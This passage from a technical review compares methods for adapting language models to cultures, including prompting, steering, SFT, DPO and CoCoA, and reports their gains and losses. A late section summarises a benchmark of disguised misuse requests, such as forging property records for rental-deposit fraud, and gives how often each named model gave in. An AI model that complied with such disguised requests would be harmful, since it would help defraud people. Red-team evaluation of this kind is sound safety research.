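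CARE has a subtler version of the problem because GPT-4o was the judge and also wrote one of the nine replies to each question. Given its high scores, it probably wrote many of the preferred replies. DPO may therefore have trained the smaller models to write like GPT-4o, which GPT-4o might then score higher. The judge's close agreement with native speakers makes this less worrying, but the researchers did not report separate human ratings of the models before and after training.

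### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

The best evidence that training carries over to other question formats comes from CARE. Models trained on its long answers also improved on two other tests of cultural knowledge, one with short answers and one with multiple-choice questions, except on the Arabic part of the multiple-choice test. The transfer is modest because all three formats test knowledge.

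CultureRL was also tested on texts much like those used by Adilazuarda and colleagues. Its average F1 score on offensive language and related problems rose from 41.2 to 48.3, while SFT reached 42.7. SFT's small gain agrees with the finding that imitating survey answers does little for this task, and CultureRL's larger gain suggests that the training method was part of the reason.

Zhao and colleagues also compared answers to open questions. In one example, someone asks whether they would still have to pay for a relative's care home or funeral after cutting off their family. The Iraqi model trained with SFT had chosen the typical Iraqi answers to related survey questions, but here it gave general advice about complex family dynamics. The CultureRL model answered yes, because family is very important in Iraq. GPT-4o, given a list of the country's norms, preferred CultureRL's answers to SFT's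 in most of the nine countries.

SFT thus taught the model which option to choose but not to use the same value in its own writing. CultureRL did better at the latter, but a judge with a list of norms will favour a reply that states one. An Iraqi who has broken with their family might find the general advice more useful.

None of these studies tested whether a model writes better messages to a reader from another culture. CARE teaches a model to explain how to address a boss, and CultureRL teaches it to say that work comes first. A model with either skill may still write Tanaka a tactless refusal. To train it to refuse tactfully, a developer would probably need pairs of real workplace messages and people who receive such messages to choose the one they prefer in each pair.

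## Experiments that compare the methods directly

To rank the methods, researchers have to apply them to the same model in a single experiment, and few have done so. Two results from separate experiments show why this is necessary. Naming Jordan in the prompt brought GPT-4o far closer to that country's survey answers, while training on CARE raised Gemma 2 9B's score on the Japanese test only slightly. These results can't show whether prompting works better than training, because they come from different models, cultures and tests, and nobody can convert a judge's score into a distance on the cultural map. GPT-4o also had far more room to improve on Jordan than on most countries.

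### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The model, the target culture and the test should be the same for every method. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) compares Qwen 3.5 9B before and after fine-tuning on survey answers. The original model ran on an outside provider's servers and the fine-tuned versions ran locally, so part of the difference in their results could come from the software or its settings. *CoCoA* (2026) checks for such problems. Its test of cultural prompts adds an instruction to each question and leaves the questions and scoring unchanged. With an empty instruction, the program reproduces the unadapted model's results, which suggests that nothing else differs.

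Each method should also get a similar amount of tuning. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, automatic search beat a hand-written prompt in most settings, so a method that outperforms one hand-written prompt may do so only because the prompt was poor. Too little tuning can also put steering at a disadvantage, as when Dao-Sy and colleagues tried it at one layer with one strength.

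The hardest thing to equalise in these comparisons is the information each method receives. A prompt may contain only a country's name, while a training set contains thousands of judgements about what people there prefer. If fine-tuning gives better results, the reason could be the method or the data. A fair test would put the same norms into a prompt and into training examples, but none of the experiments below does quite that.

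### Four interventions on one model

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) compares a persona prompt, activation steering and two adapters as ways to make Gemma 3 12B give the same answers to English questions as it gives when asked in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions have several defensible answers. The chess champion Boris Spassky, for example, held both Russian and French citizenship, and a model may give a different one in each language.

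Manev asked each question ten times at each of two levels of randomness and counted the answers. The Jensen–Shannon distance then compares the share of each answer in English, P, with its share in the target language, Q:

M(i) = (P(i) + Q(i)) / 2

distance = √( ½ Σ P(i) · log₂[P(i)/M(i)] + ½ Σ Q(i) · log₂[Q(i)/M(i)] )

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two languages have no answer in common. Suppose eight of the model's ten English answers are "Russia" and two are "France", and the counts are reversed in Spanish. The distance is then 0.53. If an intervention makes the English answers split evenly and leaves the Spanish ones unchanged, the distance falls to 0.27.

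In the persona prompt, Manev asked Gemma to adopt the perspective of "a typical person born, raised, and currently living in" the target country. To build the steering vectors, Manev paired the model's answers in English with its answers in the target language and averaged the differences in activations. Manev trained the first adapter on the same pairs with DPO, using the target-language answer as the preferred one. The second adapter used the same training recipe on 50 questions per language about everyday habits.

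The pairs came in three versions. The first, strict version used only answers that appeared in one language and not the other, which left about eight test subjects per language. The second used every combination of different answers, and the third also included pairs of identical answers, which give the training contradictory signals. Both had about 25 test subjects per language. The table shows distances from the target language's answers.

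| Target and version | No adaptation | Persona prompt | Steering | Adapter trained on facts | Adapter trained on habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian, different answers | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.522 |
| German, different answers | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 | 0.439 |
| Spanish, different answers | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 | 0.428 |
| Spanish, identical answers included | 0.423 | 0.468 | 0.433 | 0.348 | 0.413 |

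All the improvements for Bulgarian and German in this table are statistically significant, but none of the changes for Spanish is. The prompt achieved the smallest distance in five of the nine combinations of language and version. The average distance over all nine fell from 0.60 to 0.53 with the prompt, steering and the adapter trained on facts, and to 0.55 with the adapter trained on habits. The three leading methods were thus practically tied on the task for which Manev tuned the steering vectors and the first adapter.

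Steering needed the most tuning. Manev tried 720 combinations of settings for each vector (48 layers and 15 strengths), and the best settings varied widely between languages. He used the same prompt and training recipe throughout.

### New choices and ordinary facts

The methods differed much more on the questions about habits, which Manev also used to test whether the changes carried over to culture more broadly. Each question describes a situation in English and offers two options. One is about when "you" sit down for dinner, and the options are about 7 p.m. (English-speaking) and about 10 p.m. (Spanish). Another is about what to do with empty plastic bottles, which Germans return to a shop for a deposit. The table shows how often the model chose the target culture's option.

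| | Bulgarian | German | Spanish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 46% | 32% | 20% | 32.7% |
| Persona prompt | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86.0% |
| Steering | 46% | 32% | 22% | 33.3% |
| Adapter trained on facts | 44% | 32% | 22% | 32.7% |

Steering raised the total by one choice out of 150. Manev left out the adapter trained on habits because its training data included these questions.

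A further test covered ordinary facts that had not needed correcting. On average, the distance changed by 0.003 with the prompt and 0.002 with either adapter, but 0.018 with steering. One Bulgarian steering vector made the answers worse for 182 subjects and better for 36, and a Spanish one made them worse for 234 and better for 58. The Bulgarian vector came from the strict version, the only one of the nine combinations in which steering had achieved the smallest distance. These figures measure shifts in the pattern of answers, not how many answers became false.

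### Is prompting really better?

Manev concludes that persona prompting was the strongest method overall. That is right for these versions of the methods, but the test of habits gave the prompt a large advantage. Its questions are addressed to "you" without specifying where "you" live, and an answer such as dinner at 7 p.m. may be wrong for someone in Spain but acceptable for someone in Chicago. The prompt supplies the location. The vector and the first adapter come from preference pairs about matters such as a chess player's citizenship, which don't indicate that the model is now answering for someone in Spain.

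The questions may also favour the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted them under instructions to make them highly typical and occasionally stereotypical, and the prompt asks for the views of a typical person. A model can do well on such questions by applying stereotypes.

A fairer test would train an adapter on some of the habits and test it on others. The adapter trained on habits moved the factual answers in the right direction in all nine combinations. If training on dinner times can affect answers about citizenship, it might well affect answers about other customs.

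Steering also does better with cultural data. *YaPO* tests Gemma 2 2B on questions about everyday behaviour in countries that share a language. For Brazil, Mozambique and Portugal, the model's average accuracy was 21.9% when the question didn't name the country and 26.2% when it did. Without the country's name, vectors learned from cultural preference pairs raised accuracy to 38.2% and vectors made by simple averaging raised it to 35.2%, both higher than the unsteered model's accuracy with the name. Some of this gain may come from learning the format of the questions, since the training and test questions belong to the same dataset. For the four Arabic-speaking places tested, the learned vectors added only one to five percentage points when the question named the place.

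But Manev's result for steering is not unusual. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), a paper on controlling models in general, notes that steering still struggles to outperform prompting. The paper aims to improve steering by training it to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations.

Manev tested only one model and three European languages. Germany, Spain and Bulgaria are fairly well documented, so the training data of a 12-billion-parameter model probably includes a good deal about their customs. Prompting might do less well for a culture that the training data barely covers.

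### Where training beat prompting

Persian politeness is one case where examples in a prompt were not enough. *Taarof* is an Iranian system of ritual courtesy in which people decline offers at first, play down compliments and insist on paying, even when a taxi driver says the ride is free. For *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) wrote 450 role-play scenarios, not all of which call for taarof. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the researchers' written expectation, and agreed with human judgements in 94% of 50 cases.

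One experiment compared prompting, SFT and DPO as ways to adapt Llama 3 8B. The prompting method put 12 worked examples in the prompt. SFT and DPO used 532 training examples built from scenarios that were not in the test. All the prompts, including the baseline, said that the scene took place in Iran.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | |
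| SFT | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |
| Native speakers, on a separate selection | 81.8% | 90.9% |

The examples in the prompt did almost as well as SFT. Judging from the percentages, 78 test scenarios called for taarof, so the gap between the two is about one scenario. DPO did far better than either and came close to the native speakers. It also improved slightly where taarof was out of place, so the model had not simply learned to refuse everything. DPO may have succeeded partly because it also learns from rejected replies. Many of these, such as "That's very kind, thank you", are polite by Western standards, so a model may not recognise them as mistakes without examples that mark them as such.

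The result is strong evidence that training can teach a manner of replying, but a better prompt might also have helped. Gohari Sadr and colleagues didn't report results for a prompt that explains the rules of taarof, and stating the relevant rule helped on NormAd. As with CARE, the judge also wrote some of the training replies, which may have raised the trained models' scores.

Larger models may have less need for fine-tuning. Writing the scenarios in Persian instead of English raised accuracy by 25 to 33 points for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, but by only 13 for Llama 3 8B. The larger models had evidently learned much more about taarof than was apparent from their English replies.

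Training also performed best in a comparison on values. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned individual people's survey answers into advice questions, each with one reply that fits the person's values and one that doesn't. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on about 18,000 such pairs for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The test used 900 open-ended dilemmas, such as whether to compete with colleagues for a promotion. A model judge scored the replies on nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE, a study of middle managers in 62 societies, and the researchers measured how far these scores were from the country's.

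DPO reduced the error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Naming the user's country in the prompt reduced it by only 1.4–6.3%, which was not statistically significant. But this prompt was much weaker than Manev's, because it only told the model that it could use this information and did not ask for a local perspective.

A second prompt gave the model the country's scores on all nine dimensions, the same numbers that the test uses as its target. The results were inconsistent and often no better than with no adaptation, apparently because the model couldn't turn a table of scores into suitable advice. Giving two methods the same facts therefore doesn't always make a comparison fair, because one may receive them in a form that it can't use.

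Agarwal and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison in which only the source of the training data differed. Both Indian datasets contained about 5,000 pairs, and the same process generated the replies. Training on data based on invented personas reduced the error by 7.0%, while training on data based on real survey answers reduced it by 18.1%. This is good evidence that real people's answers contain useful information that personas invented by a model lack.

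In a blind test, 104 people from India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's reply over the unadapted model's as more typical of their country 66% of the time. The test did not include a prompted model, and it used only questions on which the two models' scores differed most. The five trained models differed from one another only about 18% as much as the five countries did. As with DISCA, much of the improvement may therefore come from a shift that all the countries share.

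The best method differed between these experiments. An explicit prompt worked better than training on unrelated facts, while training on thousands of relevant judgements worked better than a brief mention of a country. In both cases, the better method provided more relevant information. The taarof experiment is more balanced because the examples in the prompt and the training data illustrate the same customs. In that experiment, DPO had a clear advantage on a small model.

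### Combining the methods

Developers can combine methods. Dang and colleagues added a detailed persona prompt to steering, which brought their models closer to the survey results and made the steering more precise. For each unit of intended movement along one axis of the cultural map, Llama moved 0.53 units along the other axis, down from 0.72 with steering alone. The improvement was much smaller for Gemma and Qwen.

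Prompts and steering vectors need to be tuned together when they are combined. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, changing the prompt changed which layer was best for steering, so a developer who finds the best prompt and the best vector separately may end up with two that work poorly together.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined fine-tuning with guided generation in *HiCAP*. They first fine-tuned Phi-4 on dialogues labelled for culture and personality, then trained it to use written instructions and example dialogues. When generating a reply, the system fills in an instruction template with details such as tone and formality, and retrieves examples from a collection of simulated conversations.

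They also added trained gates, which control how strongly each layer changes the activations:

g = (1 − α) · m + α · r

new activations = g · (layer's output) + (1 − g) · (old activations)

*m* depends on the culture, while *r* depends on the personality and the text so far. Suppose *m* is 0.8, *r* is 0.4 and α, the weight on *r*, is 0.25. Then *g* is 0.7, so the new activations take 70% from the layer's output and 30% from the old activations. α grows in later layers, so culture sets the general style and personality adjusts it.

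Shen and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out what each adds. They measured the share of distinct words and word pairs in the replies, and perplexity, which is lower when a text is easier for a language model to predict.

| Version | Different words | Different word pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted Phi-4 | 7.0% | 32.3% | 18.04 |
| HiCAP without the gates | 7.3% | 34.0% | 17.04 |
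| HiCAP without the second round of training | 7.3% | 34.3% | 17.18 |
| HiCAP without a choice of templates | 7.4% | 34.4% | 16.52 |
| HiCAP without the first round of training | 7.6% | 35.4% | 16.91 |
| HiCAP without example dialogues | 7.9% | 36.5% | 15.98 |
| Full HiCAP | 8.5% | 39.2% | 15.78 |

Every part helped, and the example dialogues helped least. Removing either the gates or the second round of training lost more than three quarters of the gain in word variety. Those two losses add up to more than the whole gain, so the two parts must depend on each other. A developer who adopted only one of them could not expect the gain that the table seems to show for it.

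However, none of these three measures shows cultural fit. A reply to a Japanese manager could use varied words and flow smoothly but open with "Hi Kenji". The main results include similarity to reference replies, on which HiCAP scored slightly higher than GPT-4o (0.700 against 0.694 on a test with scenarios from six countries). But that comparison is between a specially trained system and a general one, and the results for HiCAP with parts removed don't include similarity.

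Even after fine-tuning, adding explicit cultural cues to the prompt brought the personality expressed in the model's answers closer to that of people in each country. The gains were largest for South Africa, India and Saudi Arabia and smaller for the United States.

Dialogue quality doesn't seem to have dropped. Perplexity fell, and three model judges rated about 98% of HiCAP's replies as fluent and coherent. But the judges didn't rate the unadapted model's replies for comparison, and Shen and colleagues didn't ask people from the six countries whether the replies suited them.

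## Losses in knowledge, reasoning and variety

The most common retention test is MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. A model may score lower after adaptation only because it has stopped answering in the required form, as Llama and Gemma often did after training on NormAd, and not because it has lost knowledge.

A test for forgetting should leave out the subjects covered in training, because gains there could hide losses elsewhere. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trains models on mathematics, so it removes the mathematics questions from MMLU before measuring forgetting. After cultural training, a developer could use only the questions that Global-MMLU labels as not depending on culture.

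Averages can also hide losses if a model forgets some answers while learning others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts new errors and corrected errors separately. After instruction tuning, new errors lowered the scores of four Qwen2.5 models on questions about culture by 11.7 to 16.5 points, while corrected errors raised them by only 3.0 to 7.9. On common sense questions, new errors lowered scores by 3.7 to 7.0 points. Ordinary training, like cultural training, can thus damage abilities it does not target, including cultural knowledge.

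### Why training causes losses

One cause of these losses is narrow training data. If a model trains only on etiquette, nothing in the training stops its algebra from getting worse. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) summarises earlier findings that this "catastrophic forgetting" increases as training continues, and that adapters usually preserve more of the model's existing abilities than full fine-tuning does but learn the new task less well. The training method alone doesn't predict the size of the loss, so developers have to measure it.

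The loss also depends on whether the training examples include reasoning. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that training a model on multiple-choice science questions with only the answers lowered its accuracy on school mathematics by 14.6 points. Examples that included reasoning did less harm, and when the reasoning came from a model trained by reinforcement learning, the mathematics score stayed close to the original. Survey answers are also choices without reasoning, so training on them may carry a similar risk.

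Training can also overwrite weights that the model needs for something else. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) located the parts of Gemma 3 12B that matter most for cultural questions, then trained either those parts or others on two unrelated language tasks. At a high learning rate, which makes large changes to the weights at each step, training the cultural parts soon lowered cultural scores, and training the other parts lowered them later. At a fifth of that rate, the scores hardly changed in either case.

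Variety can also disappear because many scores reward the most common answer. In the dilemma where 60% of people would save the younger person, training on the majority answer teaches a model to give that answer every time. Training on individual people's answers can preserve this split, because the loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is lowest when the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 60%. The average loss is 0.67 at that probability and 0.98 at 90%. But if the program always picks the most likely answer, even a model that has learned the 60% split will always give the majority's answer.

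### Cultural examples and cultural tags

Sahu and colleagues tried two ways of using the tags from their audit of training data. Both experiments used Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, and a multilingual version of the Dolci instruction data. The team made this version by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages.

One experiment fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, which already follows instructions, on the 15% of examples that the tagger had marked as cultural. The other trained the base model on all 3.1 million examples, once with tags and once without.

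The tags record each request's subject, task, type of cultural content, country and language. For "Write a formal email to my boss in Korea", the task is writing a message, the cultural content is social interaction and the country is Korea. The program puts the tags at the end of the request and again at the start of the reply. It then removes all tags from half of the requests and drops about half of each example's tags at random. The model therefore learns to fill in missing tags before it writes the reply. This is similar to telling a model to work out the user's background before answering, which helped models choose the right units.

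| Test (% correct) | Tiny Aya Global | The same, fine-tuned on cultural examples | Base model trained without tags | Base model trained with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms (NormAd) | 70.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| Everyday cultural knowledge | 32.8 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| Avoiding social bias | 67.0 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| General knowledge | 53.5 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 |

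Fine-tuning on cultural examples raised the social norms score by only 0.2 points but lowered mathematics by 5.0 and general knowledge by 1.6. Using tags raised the norms score by 8.0 points and general knowledge by 2.3, and left the average mathematics score unchanged.

However, the two experiments have different baselines. Training with tags did not lower mathematics scores compared with the same training without tags, but the resulting model was worse than Tiny Aya Global at everything except social norms. It was no better at mathematics than the model that had lost five points. So the results don't show that adding tags to a finished model would improve it without losses.

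It is also unclear whether the cultural content caused the loss in mathematics. Tiny Aya's developers had trained the Global version on a larger and more carefully chosen mix of data, so further training on any 15% of Dolci might have made it worse at mathematics. Fine-tuning on a random sample of the same size would have tested this.

The gain from tags also depends on how the model answers the questions about norms.

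| Questions about social norms | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| Several languages, direct answer | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| Several languages, reasoning first | 68.6 | 64.7 |
| English, direct answer | 72.6 | 75.4 |
| English, reasoning first | 70.6 | 66.9 |

Tags improved results when the model answered directly but worsened them when it reasoned first. The 8.0 points are the best of these four results, and each result comes from a single run. Average accuracy in mathematics did not change, but with tags it fell from 61.6% to 49.6% in Spanish and rose from 52.0% to 60.8% in Chinese.

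### Adapting only when there is a cue

A model can also lose the ability to leave culture out of replies where it isn't relevant. After training on Korean data, for instance, it might recommend *sikhye*, a sweet rice drink, to anyone who mentions being thirsty. *CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues) is a training method designed to prevent this.

The training uses pairs of sentences to complete. One contains a cultural cue, such as "A representative Korean dessert drink", and the other doesn't, such as "Alone at home, drinking". The model scores the same two items, here *sikhye* and espresso, as endings for both sentences. The score is

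s = log p(item | sentence) − α · log p(item)

The second term keeps "espresso" from winning just because it is a common word. The gap *g* is the local item's score minus the Western item's score. Leaving out scaling constants, the losses are:

- with a cue: −log σ(g)
- without a cue: g²

If *g* is 2, the loss is only 0.13 with a cue but 4 without one. To keep the loss low, the model therefore has to score the local item, *sikhye*, higher when the sentence mentions Korea and score both items equally otherwise. Another term keeps the gap close to its original value in sentences without a cue.

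Lee and colleagues trained adapters for four models in ten languages, using Arabic and Asian cultures, and tested them on new sentences and items. They measured how often the Western item scored higher, which should be 0% with a cue and 50% without one. On average, it fell from 43% to 24% with a cue and ended at 50.2% without one. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B across the ten languages.

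| Method | Western item preferred, with a cue | Western item preferred, without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.4% | 43.4% |
| Persona prompt | 36.2% | 40.5% |
| Persona prompt that also asks for a comparison with Western culture | 36.9% | 42.1% |
| *CoCoA* | 15.2% | 50.3% |

The prompts hardly helped when a sentence contained a cultural cue, and they pushed the model further towards local items when it didn't. This is a drawback of using a persona prompt for every request. But the test may understate the effect of prompting. The sentences with a cue already indicate the culture, and this version of Llama is a base model that has not been trained to follow instructions. Qwen3 8B, which has had that training, also changed little, but the test scored possible endings instead of having it write a reply.

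A model can easily overadapt when trained without the loss for neutral sentences. Llama, trained this way, preferred the Western item in 13.4% of cases with a cue and in only 37.0% without one, so it leaned away from Western items even without a cue. The balance between the losses had to be adjusted by hand for seven of the 40 combinations of model and language. A single adapter for all ten languages worked nearly as well as separate ones when there was a cue (17.2%), but leaned towards Western items when there was none (56.2%).

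The training did little damage to other abilities. Average scores across Llama's 50 adapters fell by at most 0.38 points on five tests of knowledge, common sense, science, language understanding and truthfulness. Two tests of social stereotypes showed no increase in bias. The five ability tests did not cover mathematics or writing, and choosing between two drinks is a much narrower task than writing a tactful message.

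Real conversations often contain only indirect cues about a user's culture. *CCBENCH* (2026) places such cues in the conversations that precede a question about health. Models readily refrained from applying a cultural norm when the user didn't follow it, but rarely applied one when the user did. Asking the models to reason about culture first helped only slightly.

### When disagreement disappears

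Opinions have no right answers, so accuracy can't measure whether a model preserves their variety. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) instead compared models with real respondents to the World Values Survey (WVS) from 14 countries. A persona prompt described each respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and the model answered 31 of the survey's questions as that person.

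For a question with *n* ordered options, the similarity between answers *a* and *b* is

S = 1 − |a − b| / (n − 1)

If the options have no order, S is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity S between the model's answer and the real person's. Diversity is the average of 1 − S between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both are scaled to run from 0 to 100.

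The following invented example has five ordered options and four people in each of two countries. One model gives varied answers but assigns them to the wrong people, while the other always answers 3.

| | Answers, country A | Answers, country B | Average in each country | Alignment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 3, 3, 5 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3 | 100 | 37.5 |
| Varied model | 5, 3, 3, 1 | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 3 | 50 | 37.5 |
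| Uniform model | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 75 | 0 |

Both models match each country's average exactly, so their survey distance would be zero. The uniform model also has the higher alignment, even though its answers contain no disagreement. Diversity isn't good in itself, since the varied model's answers are as varied as people's but often wrong.

Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on the answers of 20 people per country. They deliberately kept differing answers in the training data, but diversity still collapsed. Alignment rose for every model, by between 1.7 points for Gemma 2 and 11.9 for Mistral.

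| Model | Diversity | Share of answers that match people's most common one | Different answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 41% → 48% | 2.5 → 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 41% → 58% | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 42% → 57% | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 41% → 56% | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 39% → 52% | 2.4 → 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40% → 55% | 2.6 → 1.2 |
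| People | 37.9 | 50% | 3.6 |

After training, Gemma and Qwen2.5 gave nearly everyone the same answer to each question, regardless of country, age or education. Five of the six models chose the most common human answer more often than people do. Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data made little difference to this uniformity, so those two countries' dominance in the data doesn't fully explain it.

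The models did not always choose the majority's answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly every fine-tuned model always answered "not very much". Zhang and colleagues suggest that this option is safe because it is close to most people's answers. But "somewhat" would have been closer on average, since more than half chose it. SFT also does not reward a model for choosing an option close to the respondent's answer, so the reason for this choice remains unclear.

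The test always used the model's most likely answer. As in the example with a 60% majority, this hides any disagreement that the model has learned as probabilities. People of the same country, age and education still disagree, so no model could fully match human diversity this way. The unadapted models were tested the same way and gave more varied answers, so fine-tuning did make the top answer depend less on the persona. Sampling answers according to their probabilities would show how much disagreement the models retained.

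Zhang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models by comparing the most active units in each layer before and after training. In most cases, less than 10% of the units that were most active before training remained so afterwards. They argue that fine-tuning squeezes cultures into a small part of the model's internal space, which leaves too little room for differences. They acknowledge that the measurements fit this idea but don't prove it.

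Alignment can also fall for some groups even when the average rises. For the Nigerian group that the models matched least well, alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6 in Qwen2.5 but rose in three of the other models. When the training data left out the United States and Australia, the group's alignment fell in all six models.

The study covers only SFT and multiple-choice answers. Preference training might preserve more variety, but the DPO-trained models in *PLURAL* also differed from one another much less than their countries did. Survey answers are a poor measure of variety in writing. A model could give every Japanese persona the same opinion of work and still write many different refusals to a dinner invitation.

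### Cultural sensitivity and resistance to misuse

Another ability worth preserving is refusing harmful requests. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether culturally sensitive models also resist misuse. They compared ten leading models from 2025 and early 2026, along with 27 models each specialised in the language of one of nine countries.

The misuse test contains 4,500 disguised requests for harmful help in ten countries, such as a request to forge property records for a Korean rental-deposit fraud. The cultural test contains 1,000 ordinary requests in which one detail would cause offence or legal trouble. For example, a user in Türkiye might mention planning to throw away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. The model passes if it detects the problem. A language model scored both tests, and its scores matched those of human annotators in 83%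 of the misuse cases and 88% of the cultural ones.

| Model | Misuse attempts that succeeded | Cultural problems noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.1% | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.2% | 42.8% |
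| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 11.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Models that noticed more cultural problems tended to give in to fewer misuse attempts (r = −0.74). But this correlation depends largely on Llama and Mistral, which did badly on both tests. Among the seven models without downloadable weights, it was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.27). Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the most cultural problems but gave in to 43% of the misuse attempts. The researchers kept only attacks that had worked on at least one of three older OpenAI and Google models, which may have put those companies' newer models at a disadvantage.

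A specialised model can look safe because it performs poorly. CroissantLLM, a small French model, gave harmful help in only 8.0% of cases, but 62.9% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent, and it detected none of the cultural problems. If cultural fine-tuning garbled a model's output, a test that counted only harmful replies would show an improvement. Tests of misuse should therefore count incoherent replies separately from refusals.

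A quiz on cultural knowledge could miss a loss of sensitivity in practice. The ten leading models recognised an average of 83.2% of the problems when users asked more directly about the sensitive plans, but only 49.9% when the same problems were details in larger tasks. Grok's rate fell from 83.9% to 25.4%.

Choi and colleagues compared finished models, not the same model before and after adaptation, so their results don't show whether cultural training weakens refusals. They do show that both tests are needed, even when a model does well on one.

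### Which losses researchers have measured

The table lists the main losses reported in studies of each method, and some possible losses that those studies did not test. Other researchers may have tested some of these.

| Method | Losses measured | Not tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural prompting | Up to 4.6 points of general knowledge; slightly more uniform stories; local preferences where there was no cue | Mathematics; resistance to misuse |
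| Guidance through scores | 4 points on social norms when the prompt already stated the rule; up to 18 points of mathematics with a prompt unrelated to culture | Mathematics with a cultural prompt; variety of writing |
| Activation steering | 2.4 to 4.4 points of general knowledge; changed answers about ordinary facts | Mathematics; fluency, except as a minimum requirement |
| SFT | 5.0 points of mathematics; 1.6 of general knowledge; most of the variety in survey answers | Resistance to misuse |
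| DPO | Almost none on general knowledge | Variety of writing; resistance to misuse |
| *CoCoA* | At most 0.4 points on five general tests | Mathematics; quality and variety of writing |

The figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The losses also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A user can delete a prompt, and a developer can switch off a steering vector or detach an adapter for requests where culture doesn't matter. Full fine-tuning changes the original weights, so reversing the losses requires a saved copy of the old model or more training.
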